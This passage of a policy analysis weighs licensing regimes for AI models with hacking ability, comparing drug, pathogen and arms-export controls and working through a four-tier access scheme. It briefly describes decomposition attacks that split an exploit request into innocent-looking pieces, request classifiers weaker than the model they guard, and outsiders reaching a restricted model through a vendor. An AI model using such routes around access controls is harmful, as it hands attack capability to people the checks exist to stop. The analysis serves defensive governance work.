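With a six-month lag, cutting the delay from five months to one makes the license last five times as long. The government can seldom do much about the lag (*g*), which depends on foreign laboratories, but the delay (*d*) is largely a matter of procedure. The older regimes are slow. A temporary DEA order for a new fentanyl analogue typically took over a year, and a scheme that slow would restrict each model only after an open equivalent was available. The June letter to Anthropic took effect the same day, but it had no published criteria.

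Holding the model back until the scheme is ready would keep it from outsiders for all six months, but defenders would also go without it for the first *d*. Defenders would still have the model without outsiders having it for a period of *g* − *d*. A company can reduce *d* to almost nothing by vetting users before launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The formula gives an upper limit because stolen credentials or a bypassed safeguard can end the restraint early. It also leaves out displacement, in which outsiders use another company's closed model instead of waiting for an open one. On the other hand, an open model that matches a closed one on a test may be worse at tasks the test didn't cover, and attackers need time to learn to use it.

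### Whether a few months is enough to patch

The usual reply to concerns about these short periods is that defenders need only enough time to fix the flaws the new model can find. For this reason, AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Glasswing's members had nearly five months between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study from June, examined 18 Firefox security patches and found a median of 19 days between a fix becoming public and its release to users. That is shorter than even the one-month period in the table, but it leaves out the time needed to find the flaw and write the fix. Firefox is also close to the best case, because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart it. Businesses typically take many weeks or months to fix a flaw in their systems, so one month would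 do little for most of them, and five months would still be too short for some.

Patching can also put users at risk. Mozilla develops Firefox's code in public, so attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw is before users have the update. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out, and it produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. A person only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000.

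Firefox now gets updates roughly every week. If a fix is public for a full week before release, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days to use it. Mozilla and others could keep fixes private until release, or release them sooner. The experiment also gives some reason for optimism, because similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of attempts, and the attacks on the latest Firefox versions depended on another, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched.

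Recent events suggest that defenders are not keeping up. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the run of critical flaws disclosed in October strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert expects the number of new flaws to take a long time to level off. The surge partly reflects harder work by defenders, but each flaw found adds to the queue of patches.

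A Lawfare column concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. That is probably right about any single model once an open equivalent is released. It is a weaker argument against restricting the newest models, because a license can give a hospital, for example, time to secure its computers. The hospital benefits only if it installs the patches before an open equivalent is released, and a vetted access program cannot make it do so.

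## What the regimes cost and how they leak

Licensing delays attackers, but it requires every applicant to pay fees, fill out forms and wait, and the delay is shorter if attackers get the model anyway. The table compares the burden on applicants and the leaks in five of the older regimes.

| Regime | Licensees | Who pays | Fee | Vetting | Time to approval | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
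| DEA registration | Over 2.2 million | Registrants | From $888 per three years (prescribers) to $3,699 per year (manufacturers) | Light: state license, database searches | Most renewals automatic; 45-day limit for some researchers | Careless or corrupt registrants |
| Select agents | 230 institutions, 8,902 people | Taxpayers and laboratories | None | Deep: FBI check, written plans, inspections | Up to several years for an institution | Insiders, on thin evidence |
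| Pseudoephedrine | None; buyers show ID | Manufacturers and shops | None for buyers | Very light: ID and a running total | Immediate | Smurfing, then Mexican supply |
| ITAR | About 14,500 companies and other bodies | Registrants | $3,000 a year or more | Moderate: officers' records and ownership, then a review of most transfers | About 30 days to register, 43 on average for a license | Mistakes by registered companies |
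| License Exception ACE | Unknown, because exporters don't apply | Exporters | None | The exporter checks its own customer | Immediate | Probably foreign suppliers |

Drug registrants pay for their own regulator. The DEA has requested $676 million for its diversion program in fiscal 2027. That is about $307 per registrant, close to the $296 a year that a prescriber pays. The DEA must also give the Treasury the first $15 million of each year's fees, so registrants pay slightly more than the program costs. Select-agent laboratories pay no fee, and taxpayers fund the inspectors.

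### What the paperwork costs

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to estimate how long their forms take to fill out. The DEA estimates 20 minutes for a first application from a prescriber, pharmacy or hospital and 10 minutes for a renewal. It values that time at $165.11 an hour, a doctor's wage plus benefits. At that rate, the time spent on about 670,000 forms a year costs $22.5 million, or $34 per form. A registration lasts three years, so the annual cost is about $11 per registration.

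The State Department's *Statement of Registration* estimates that each ITAR form takes two hours, valued at $77.10 an hour, and expects 16,600 forms from 15,200 registrants because some file amendments. For select agents, CDC's *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2024) estimates that 233 institutions spend a total of 3,504 hours a year on paperwork. That notice gives no hourly rate, but in 2020 CDC used $38.24, the average of a manager's wage and a clerk's. In September 2026 CDC proposed raising the estimate to 8,919 hours, partly because earlier estimates had been too low, according to Learn Laws.

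| Regime | Hours per licensee per year | Agency's hourly rate | Cost at that rate | Cost at $77.10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA (prescribers, pharmacies, hospitals) | 0.07 | $165.11 | $11 | $5 |
| ITAR registration | 2.2 | $77.10 | $168 | $168 |
| Select agents, 2024 estimate | 15 | $38.24 | $575 | $1,160 |
| Select agents, 2026 proposal | 39 | $38.24 | $1,483 | $2,990 |

The select-agent rows assume that the 2020 wage still applies, and the last of them also assumes that there are still 230 institutions. The final column is the fairer comparison because the State Department doubles the wage to cover overhead, while CDC adds nothing for overhead.

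These figures are rough estimates. The State Department recently doubled its estimate for the ITAR form from one hour to two. CDC estimates that an institution spends one hour a year on its security plan, which seems implausibly low for a laboratory that holds plague. But CDC's per-institution figure is also inflated by reports of newly identified agents, which account for 917 of its 3,504 hours and often come from diagnostic laboratories outside the register. Without those reports, the 2024 figure falls to about 11 hours per institution.

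The official estimates also leave out most of the cost of compliance. On the DEA form, prescribers confirm that they have completed eight hours of addiction training, which is worth about $1,300 at the agency's own rate, or roughly 40 times the cost of the form. Drug manufacturers and distributors use a different form, which takes 25 minutes the first time, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Seeks Feedback on Drug Form Renewals*, but they also have to build secure storage and report their sales. A separate ITAR requirement for security plans and screening records takes about 10,000 organizations 10 hours per response, according to PolicyRisk's *State Dept's Endless Quest for Security Paperwork Feedback* (2026). The official estimates are therefore best read as a minimum, though they do suggest that the select-agent program requires far more of each licensee than the others do.

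### Five leak routes

Select-agent regulators worry most about licensed insiders, people who pass the checks and then misuse their access. This is largely because of the 2001 anthrax letters, a disputed case that predates the checks. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded no thefts in 2024, though an inventory would not reveal the theft of a trace of a culture. The program referred 14 security-related matters to the FBI that year, but its summary does not give the outcomes, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involved attempted theft.

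Careless or corrupt licensees, such as pill mills that sell prescriptions or arms companies that misclassify parts, caused most of the leaks from drug registration and, as far as anyone can tell, from ITAR. The DEA could not tell from its shipment records which pills were going to patients and which to dealers. Arms regulators rely mostly on companies to report their own violations, but companies have a mixed incentive to do so because the Justice Department does not have to give voluntary disclosures any weight, as the State Department (2026) notes.

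Methamphetamine producers got around the limits on cold medicine by pooling small purchases from many buyers, known as smurfs. Buying the medicine for a producer is a crime, but smurfs kept their purchases under the limit, so the sales database was worst at detecting the buyers who mattered most. Its count of blocked sales therefore does not measure how much medicine reached producers this way.

When chemists kept altering fentanyl, the main problem for the drug schedules was substitutes that were not listed. Police laboratories provide the best figures on these substitutes, but they find only compounds they can recognize, and a new drug may circulate for months before anyone has a test for it.

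Foreign suppliers eventually provided most American methamphetamine. They are probably also the main leak in the intrusion-software rules, since a government that can't buy American spyware can buy it elsewhere, but nobody has measured the spyware trade well enough to be sure. Methamphetamine is the best-measured case because economists studied the drug's price and purity, which would have changed if less of it had reached users, whether or not the police had found the source.

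That approach is better than counting detected leaks, because the count depends on how hard the agency looks. Suppose an agency finds 20 diversions in a year. The true number is 40 if it detects half of them and 2,000 if it detects 1 percent. Hiring more inspectors would probably raise the count even if diversion were falling. None of the agencies' figures above includes a detection rate, so a regime with few reported leaks may be secure or may just be bad at finding them.

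### Screening 100,000 applicants

Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a restricted model and 100 of them are malicious. If a check catches 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the rest, it admits 10 malicious applicants and refuses 1,998 honest ones, who make up about 96 percent of everyone refused.

The check is still useful because it cuts the share of malicious people from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,800 users. But a refusal is poor evidence that someone is dangerous. If companies shared their refusals as a blacklist, most entries would be mistakes, so a shared list should contain only users removed for proven misuse.

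The next table changes one number at a time. All the rates are invented. The fractions are averages, so 0.03 malicious users admitted means about a 3 percent chance that one gets in.

| Applicants | Malicious | Malicious caught | Honest wrongly refused | Malicious admitted | Honest refused | Honest share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 90% | 2% | 10 | 1,998 | 96% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99% | 2% | 1 | 1,998 | 95% |
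| 100,000 | 100 | 90% | 0.2% | 10 | 200 | 69% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 90% | 2% | 0.03 | 6 | 96% |
| 300 | 3 | 90% | 2% | 0.3 | 6 | 69% |

A better detector keeps out nine more attackers but doesn't reduce the number of honest people refused. They can appeal, but appeals also let in some attackers. If a second reviewer decides 90 percent of the 2,088 refusals correctly, the number of honest people refused falls to about 200, but nine of the 90 refused attackers win their appeals, raising the number admitted from 10 to 19. At two hours per appeal, the work would take about two full-time staff.

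If 300 institutions apply, only about six are wrongly refused, and an official can phone each applicant to sort out the mistake. But each institution has many users. Select-agent institutions have about 39 approved people each, and at that rate 300 institutions would have roughly 11,600. If one in 1,000 is malicious, that makes about 12 malicious people, and a check on the institution may not catch any of them, so someone still has to vet the staff.

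Real checks may work quite differently from the invented one. In 2024 the FBI refused 18 people and the select-agent program granted 4,210 approvals, a refusal rate of about 0.4 percent. Refusals are based mostly on matters of record, such as a conviction, so wrongful refusals are rare and the check would miss nearly every malicious applicant with a clean record.

### Vetting depth and the number of licensees

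The DEA's estimate includes $7.7 million a year for the staff who process applications from prescribers, pharmacies and hospitals, or about $11 per application. The State Department spends about $360 per ITAR registrant on reviewing registrations. CDC budgeted $19.9 million for the select-agent program in 2020, or almost $79,000 for each of the 253 institutions it counted that year. Dividing that budget by the 8,902 people approved at the end of 2024 gives roughly $2,200 per person. That figure is only a rough price for deep vetting, because the years don't match and CDC's budget also pays for inspections.

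Vetting the DEA's 2.2 million registrants at $2,200 each would cost about $4.9 billion a year, seven times the agency's diversion budget. That explains why the DEA doesn't do it, but it doesn't show that light vetting is right, because the benefit of vetting also grows with the number of applicants.

Suppose again that one applicant in 1,000 is malicious and the check catches 90 percent of them. Stopping one attacker then requires vetting about 1,111 applicants, which costs about $2.4 million. If each wrongful refusal costs an honest applicant $10,000 in lost work, refusals add about $220,000. Deep vetting is worth paying for if an attacker would do more than about $2.7 million of damage, and this threshold is the same for 300 applicants as for 300,000.

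The number of users matters for other reasons too. Goods with millions of legitimate users tend to be less dangerous in any one person's hands. A corrupt doctor can do a lot of harm with controlled drugs but can't start a plague epidemic. An agency also has a limited number of trained reviewers, so if applications grow tenfold and the staff doesn't, each application gets a tenth of the attention, whatever the rules require. And an error rate that 300 institutions would tolerate would anger many people if it applied to two million.

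The number of security professionals falls at either end of this range, depending on who counts as one. ISC2, an association that certifies them, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worldwide worked in cybersecurity, more than twice the number of DEA registrants. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only about 180,000 information security analysts, but that leaves out many programmers and administrators who do security work under other titles. A check that wrongly refused 2 percent of ISC2's total would turn away 110,000 people.

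However, most of these people never need to write an exploit. If 1 percent did (a guess), that would be 55,000 people, about six times the number approved for select agents. Deep vetting at $2,200 each would cost $121 million a year. That is about an eighth of the $1 billion that OpenAI has committed to helping essential services use its models, though it is a lot for a government program. Finding enough reviewers who can judge a security researcher's work would probably be a bigger obstacle than money.

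### Who bears the fixed costs

A flat fee takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. The basic ITAR fee of $3,000 is 1 percent of revenue for a machine shop with $300,000 in sales. A company with $5 billion in annual sales and 500 favorable determinations pays $548,500, or about 0.01 percent. Even with a $500 discount, the smallest registrants pay at least 0.8 percent.

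Large companies can also pass the burden down to their suppliers. The State Department acknowledges that some contractors insist on ITAR registration even from suppliers that the law does not require to register. An AI license could spread the same way if big customers demanded it from every testing firm they hired.

Drug registration has a similar bias toward large institutions. A dentist in solo practice and a hospital each pay $888 for three years. If 200 doctors prescribe under the hospital's registration, the fee is $4.44 per doctor. The hospital also has lawyers and a pharmacy department to handle compliance, which the dentist has to do after work.

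It is harder to show that these costs drive small organizations out. The 2010 executive order that led to the top tier of select agents, as published by CustomsMobile, cited concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. In 2024 about 36 percent of registered institutions were academic, 42 percent belonged to governments, and 22 percent were commercial or private. That fits the idea that only well-funded institutions can afford the program, but few small companies would want to work with plague anyway. The Carnegie Mellon study of anthrax and Ebola papers found that research did not become concentrated in a few large laboratories after the 2002 law, which is evidence against the idea.

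There is good evidence that licensing costs small organizations relatively more, but only weak evidence that it shrinks their share of the work. The effect could be stronger in security testing, where many firms are tiny and compete directly with large ones. A two-person firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access has to arrange background checks, controlled devices and written procedures for two people, while a large competitor can write the procedures once for 75. Anthropic's cap on approved users limits that advantage somewhat, because the competitor can't spread the cost any further.

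## A tiered license for cyber-capable models, worked through

In May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a plan for deciding who should get AI hacking abilities, an approach it called differential access. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* that the "differential" is the gap between attackers and defenders. Widening it means both helping defenders use a model and keeping the model from attackers.

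### Promote, manage or deny

The IAPS framework offers a developer three policies. The developer promotes access to a model with modest hacking ability, perhaps by publishing its weights or paying important defenders to adopt it. The developer manages access to a riskier model by checking users and giving priority to those whose work protects other people, such as software suppliers. The developer denies access to the most dangerous models by default, with exceptions for a few defenders.

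The choice also depends on the defender's maturity (how safely it can use the model) and its importance to everyone else's security. A large cloud company rates high on both. A town's water utility is important but may have no one who can supervise the model, so the framework would help it mainly through the security companies that serve it.

Scheme B, one of the framework's four examples, is for independent security researchers and academics. Most users get a model that filters out requests for dual-use work, such as writing exploits. Authorized researchers, who might come from a bug-bounty program, can make those requests after an identity check if they sign in with a second factor and accept closer logging. IAPS thought the scheme might serve tens of thousands of people. Because developers may fear liability, it suggested that governments legally protect developers who follow agreed safeguards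 and researchers who use the tools for security research.

The companies' vetted access programs now resemble Scheme B, but they rest on contracts, which can't provide that protection.

### Credentials matched to the answer

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking the model's answer before the user receives it, rather than limiting what the user may ask for, as Scheme B does. Experts sort sensitive answers into categories and choose a credential for each. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. If the user lacks the credential, the system can refuse and name the check that would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases, it can answer but keep a more detailed record.

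The design is partly a defense against decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful request into questions that look innocent on their own. If each of those questions needs a credential, clever wording no longer helps the attacker. Honest users lose nothing as long as the provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse.

Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of requests to a model. An equally crude rule for hacking would stop far more people, because programming is one of the main uses of AI models and ordinary debugging looks a lot like searching for security flaws.

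Neither design had been tested when it was published. Wybitul describes three ways to sort answers and says nobody had validated any of them for this purpose. The most original of the three, which confines each kind of sensitive knowledge to its own part of the model, was entirely theoretical. The IAPS schemes are illustrations, and nobody measured whether they would help defenders more than attackers. The 2026 programs have since shown that many security professionals will submit to checks, but not how much the checks slow attackers.

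### Later proposals

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a way to apply user licensing to released weights. Everyone downloads the same file, which behaves as an ordinary model. An authorized user also gets a key that rearranges a small part of the file and unlocks restricted abilities. A hospital could then run the full model on its own machines. But a key is as easy to copy as a password, and the developer can't cancel it on a computer it doesn't control.

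*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts auditors and authorized testers in a separate class whose access spans its tiers. That seems sensible, because someone checking a model's safeguards needs to see more than an ordinary customer at the same level.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would register models rather than users, but would also penalize businesses that buy unregistered models, much as employers are penalized for hiring someone without checking their right to work. Suspending a registration could then take a model off the market quickly, even if a foreign company had made it. The closest proposal to a true user license is *The AI Driver's Licence*, which would require a license to use any model in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act. That category is very broad, given that the cyber problem mostly concerns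 a few abilities.

### What Congress has considered

The main bills put duties on developers. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from June 2026, would make large developers publish risk assessments and hire licensed auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

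The House draft would give one group of users, the developers of critical open-source software, a right instead of a restriction. AI companies would have to let them use advanced models that can find and fix flaws. No vetted access program entitles anyone to access.

Other bills would require checks on users for different reasons. A January proposal would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, to find out whether certain foreign organizations are training AI models in American data centers (U.S. Congress, 2026). A Senate bill on chatbots would require age checks, and Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* reports that companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age. A draft described by DLA Piper (2026) would give software agents limited, revocable credentials and keep records of what they do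 for their users. These bills have much of what a user license would need, including identity checks, revocation and audit records, but none would license people to use a cyber-capable model.

### A scheme in four tiers

The scheme below is an invented example of how the parts of a tiered license might work together. A government agency writes the rules, and AI companies apply them to any hosted model that scores above a threshold on a hacking test. The tiers are based on the work a user wants to do with the model.

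| | Open | Identified | Licensed | Supervised | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability covered | Explaining flaws, reviewing and patching code | Confirming flaws, analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Writing exploits, testing named systems | Attacking live critical systems, such as a power grid | Drug schedules |
| Who qualifies | Anyone | Any adult | Organizations, and individuals with a sponsor | A few approved testing organizations | Cold-medicine buyers (Identified), select-agent laboratories (Licensed), Britain's CHECK testers (Supervised) |
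| Checks | None | Government ID, security key | Business records, a responsible official, a check on each worker, the system owner's consent | The same, plus an FBI check and approval of each job | Pharmacy ID checks, select-agent approvals, arms licenses for a named buyer and use |
| Logging | Automatic screening for attacks | User, time and type of task, kept two years | Full record of each job, kept two years | Full record, with a second person watching | Pharmacy logbooks, monitoring of staff who handle the worst pathogens |
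| Reporting duty | None | Lost credentials, within one business day | Also the user's own violations | Also any attack that spreads beyond its target, at once | Doctors' signing devices, arms exporters' disclosures, select-agent release reports |
| Review period | None | Three years | One year for the organization, three for each worker | Every job | DEA, ITAR and select-agent renewals |
| Sanction | Closed account | Suspension | Suspension of the worker, the organization or both, and fines | The same, plus prosecution | DEA suspensions, select-agent and arms penalties |

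Two further rules keep restrictions from lasting longer than they are needed. Each kind of work's tier assignment lapses after six months unless the agency renews it, just as temporary drug scheduling lapses. Work also moves down a tier once a freely downloadable model can do it equally well, because the restriction then mostly burdens honest people. IAPS recommends something similar.

Suppose a decision takes two days for the Identified tier, ten working days for Licensed and 30 days for Supervised. A Licensed user can start each new job once they have recorded the owner's consent, just as approved companies under the AUKUS arrangement can ship most items without a new license.

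### A hospital's security team

A hospital with four security staff gets Identified access in two days. The team can now confirm which of its systems have a newly announced flaw. The hospital applies for a license to test whether an intruder could reach patient records, and names its head of security as the responsible official.

The license arrives in two weeks, but the hospital also needs consent from two companies responsible for parts of its network. One makes its scanners and controls their software under a service contract, and the other hosts the patient records. The scanner company takes two months to reply. Under the scheme, the team can't attack machines connected to patients. That work is Supervised, so the hospital has to wait for an approved tester.

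The hospital has bigger difficulties than the test, however. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that hospitals run all day and can't install every patch without disrupting care. They also say that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools that fit such places, and they cite a federal program that is spending more than $40 million on finding and patching flaws in hospital equipment. Without such help, a licensed hospital might just find more flaws that it can't fix.

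### A freelance researcher in Brazil

A researcher in Recife who earns her living from bug bounties shows her passport and gets Identified access two days later. For Licensed access, she needs a bounty platform to sponsor her because she has no employer, and the platform takes three weeks to review her past reports. Wybitul warned that credentials available only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers, and suggested manual approval in the meantime. Sponsorship serves much the same purpose if the platform accepts people from every country.

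Once licensed, she can test any system on the platform's published lists. If she asks for help breaking into a local bank that isn't on a list, she won't get it, even though she means to warn the bank.

Then she spots a likely flaw in a free image library that millions of websites use. She can consent to an attack on the copy on her own laptop, but the exploit would work on all the other copies too. An owner's consent is enough to justify most penetration tests, but hers is almost useless here. The provider could run the exploit on a sealed machine, send proof of the flaw to her and the library's maintainers, and withhold the working code until they have a patch. That would protect the websites, but she would have to wait for volunteers who may be slow to answer, and her bounty may depend on a working exploit. The scheme serves her worse than the other two applicants, even though she may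 well find the most flaws per dollar.

### A testing firm with foreign staff

A penetration-testing firm in Chicago employs 40 testers, eight of them foreign citizens. It already has background checks and written procedures, so getting its license takes the standard ten working days. The Licensed tier has no nationality rule, so all 40 testers can use the model.

One tester is an Iranian citizen on a work visa. Her colleagues may still need a Commerce Department license before they give her an attack tool they built, because the exception in the intrusion-software rule doesn't cover embargoed countries. The new scheme can't remove this delay, which comes from existing export law.

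The firm then wins a contract to test a power company's live control system, which puts the job in the Supervised tier. If that tier's FBI check copies the select-agent law's nationality rule, the Iranian tester cannot work on the job. Her colleagues wait 30 days for approval, which is acceptable for a yearly test but too long if the power company has called them because someone is already inside its network. An emergency route would need an official on call at night.

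### Sorting attack from defense

The tiers are less clearly separated than the table suggests. It puts confirming a flaw in the Identified tier and exploiting it in the Licensed tier, but exploiting a flaw is often the best way to confirm it. An attacker could also split an exploit into a dozen small requests that each fall in the Identified tier, then assemble the pieces themselves.

The scheme copes with this partly by relying on the target and the owner's consent instead of judging whether the code is offensive. Mistakes also do less harm than they do now, because a user whose harmless request is put in the wrong tier gets a check they can pass, while today they may be refused outright. But a system still has to sort the requests, and Wybitul notes that this system is sometimes less capable than the model it guards, because a stronger one would slow the answers down. Attackers can exploit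 that difference. Some help meant for Licensed users will reach Identified ones, and the provider should assume that a patient attacker with a real ID can get some of it through a few weeks of small requests.

### Attackers with other models

A ransomware gang can skip the license application and use an open or foreign model. It might also get access to the restricted model, since Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that governments worried about losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones.

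The scheme can therefore only buy time, as Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, also say. The six-month expiry at least keeps the burden on honest users proportionate, because it ends once the restriction stops working. The vendor break-in is more worrying because it gave outsiders the restricted model itself, so they didn't have to wait for a substitute. Anthropic (2026) proposes that anyone with access to a less guarded version should have security that matches the harm a break-in could cause. The Licensed tier would need such a rule, which small firms would find hardest to meet.

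As for Stimson's concern, the Brazilian researcher has less reason to switch if her access depends on her record than if an order like the one in June cuts her off overnight.

### The First Amendment

Requiring a government license to use a model may restrict speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a related question, whether the government could require approval before a developer releases a model or offers it online. Mark and Scher think courts would probably give little protection to a model's weights but would protect text a person produces with a model, as an amplified form of that person's own speech. They conclude that an approval requirement would probably survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

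On that reasoning, a rejected user may have a better claim than a rejected developer, because the speech at stake is the user's. The first three safeguards are easy to write into the scheme, but the fourth is harder because applicants for the Licensed tier must prove that they are legitimate. To satisfy it, the agency would have to list grounds for refusal and prove that one applied, which is broadly how the select-agent law works. A rule that let a private sponsor decide arbitrarily whether the Brazilian researcher gets access would be hard to defend.

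Whether the rule survives a legal challenge also depends on how a court classifies it. If it restricts particular topics, the government must meet the demanding test of showing that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If it regulates what software does, regardless of the ideas the code expresses, an easier test applies, and Mark and Scher find that courts have often upheld rules on software for that reason. The scheme should therefore cover working exploits and live attacks but not explanations. A license that stopped a researcher from publishing an account of a flaw would invite a much stronger challenge.

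The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company doesn't raise the problem when it chooses on its own to turn someone away, though it might if an official pressured it to do so.

### Logs full of clients' secrets

Anyone who stole the Chicago firm's records from the AI company would learn how to break into every client the firm has tested. Some clients have contracts or legal duties that forbid the firm to share such material at all. Logs also link names to requests, which Wybitul lists as a surveillance risk.

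IAPS suggests separating the records by how much they reveal. The AI company could keep sign-in attempts, times and volumes of use for every user, because these can show that an account was stolen without exposing a client. The firm would hold the full record of each job in a form it can't secretly alter, and open it to an investigator who has a specific reason. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a computer chip, could also let software scan the contents for misuse without letting the AI company's staff read them.

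These measures make misuse slower to detect. If the full record is kept in Chicago, the provider may learn of an attack only when the victim complains. That delay seems acceptable for a firm that is audited in person and could lose its license, but not for an individual in the Identified tier, whose requests the provider should be able to read. Competition could weaken this compromise, because customers who value privacy will prefer whichever AI company keeps the fewest records. Preventing that requires a rule that binds all of the companies.

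### Friends of the official

A government or company that grants licenses can use them to reward allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as helping to decide which defenders can compete, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a closed model makes defense depend on a vendor's private choices.

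Anthropic's proposals for regulating developers include limits on the regulator that would also suit a licensing system for users. An agency could act only on listed violations, would have to treat equivalent cases alike, and might have to go to court before imposing a penalty. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a power for Congress to override a restriction. For the four tiers, the easiest protection is to publish how many people apply, how many are refused and on what grounds. Any screening for rare attackers will refuse mostly honest people, so everyone refused should also get a reason and a second reviewer.

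Favoritism would be hardest to detect in the Supervised tier, where there are few applicants and the reasons for a decision may be secret. A judge could examine the evidence in private, but a company that depends on the agency for its next job may not want to sue.

### What needs a statute

An AI company can adopt most of the table now. It can set the tiers, check identities, require security keys and proof of consent, treat self-reported mistakes leniently and publish its refusals. The largest companies already do several of these things. A company could also add the six-month expiry on its own, and it has a commercial reason to do so because customers return when restrictions lapse.

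Companies that share a list of people banned for misuse take on some legal risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they exchange information about threats, but in February 2026 Congress renewed it only through September. It is also unclear whether such a list would count as information about a threat.

The remaining elements need Congress. A company can't order an FBI check, fine a customer or send anyone to prison. It also can't protect a researcher from prosecution, give a rejected applicant a right to go to court or make its competitors keep the same logs. Mark and Scher argue that an agency would need new legislation even to run an approval system for developers, because courts expect Congress to explicitly authorize regulation this important. A license for users would probably need new legislation too. The June order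 relied on older export law, but it ended before any court had tested that approach.
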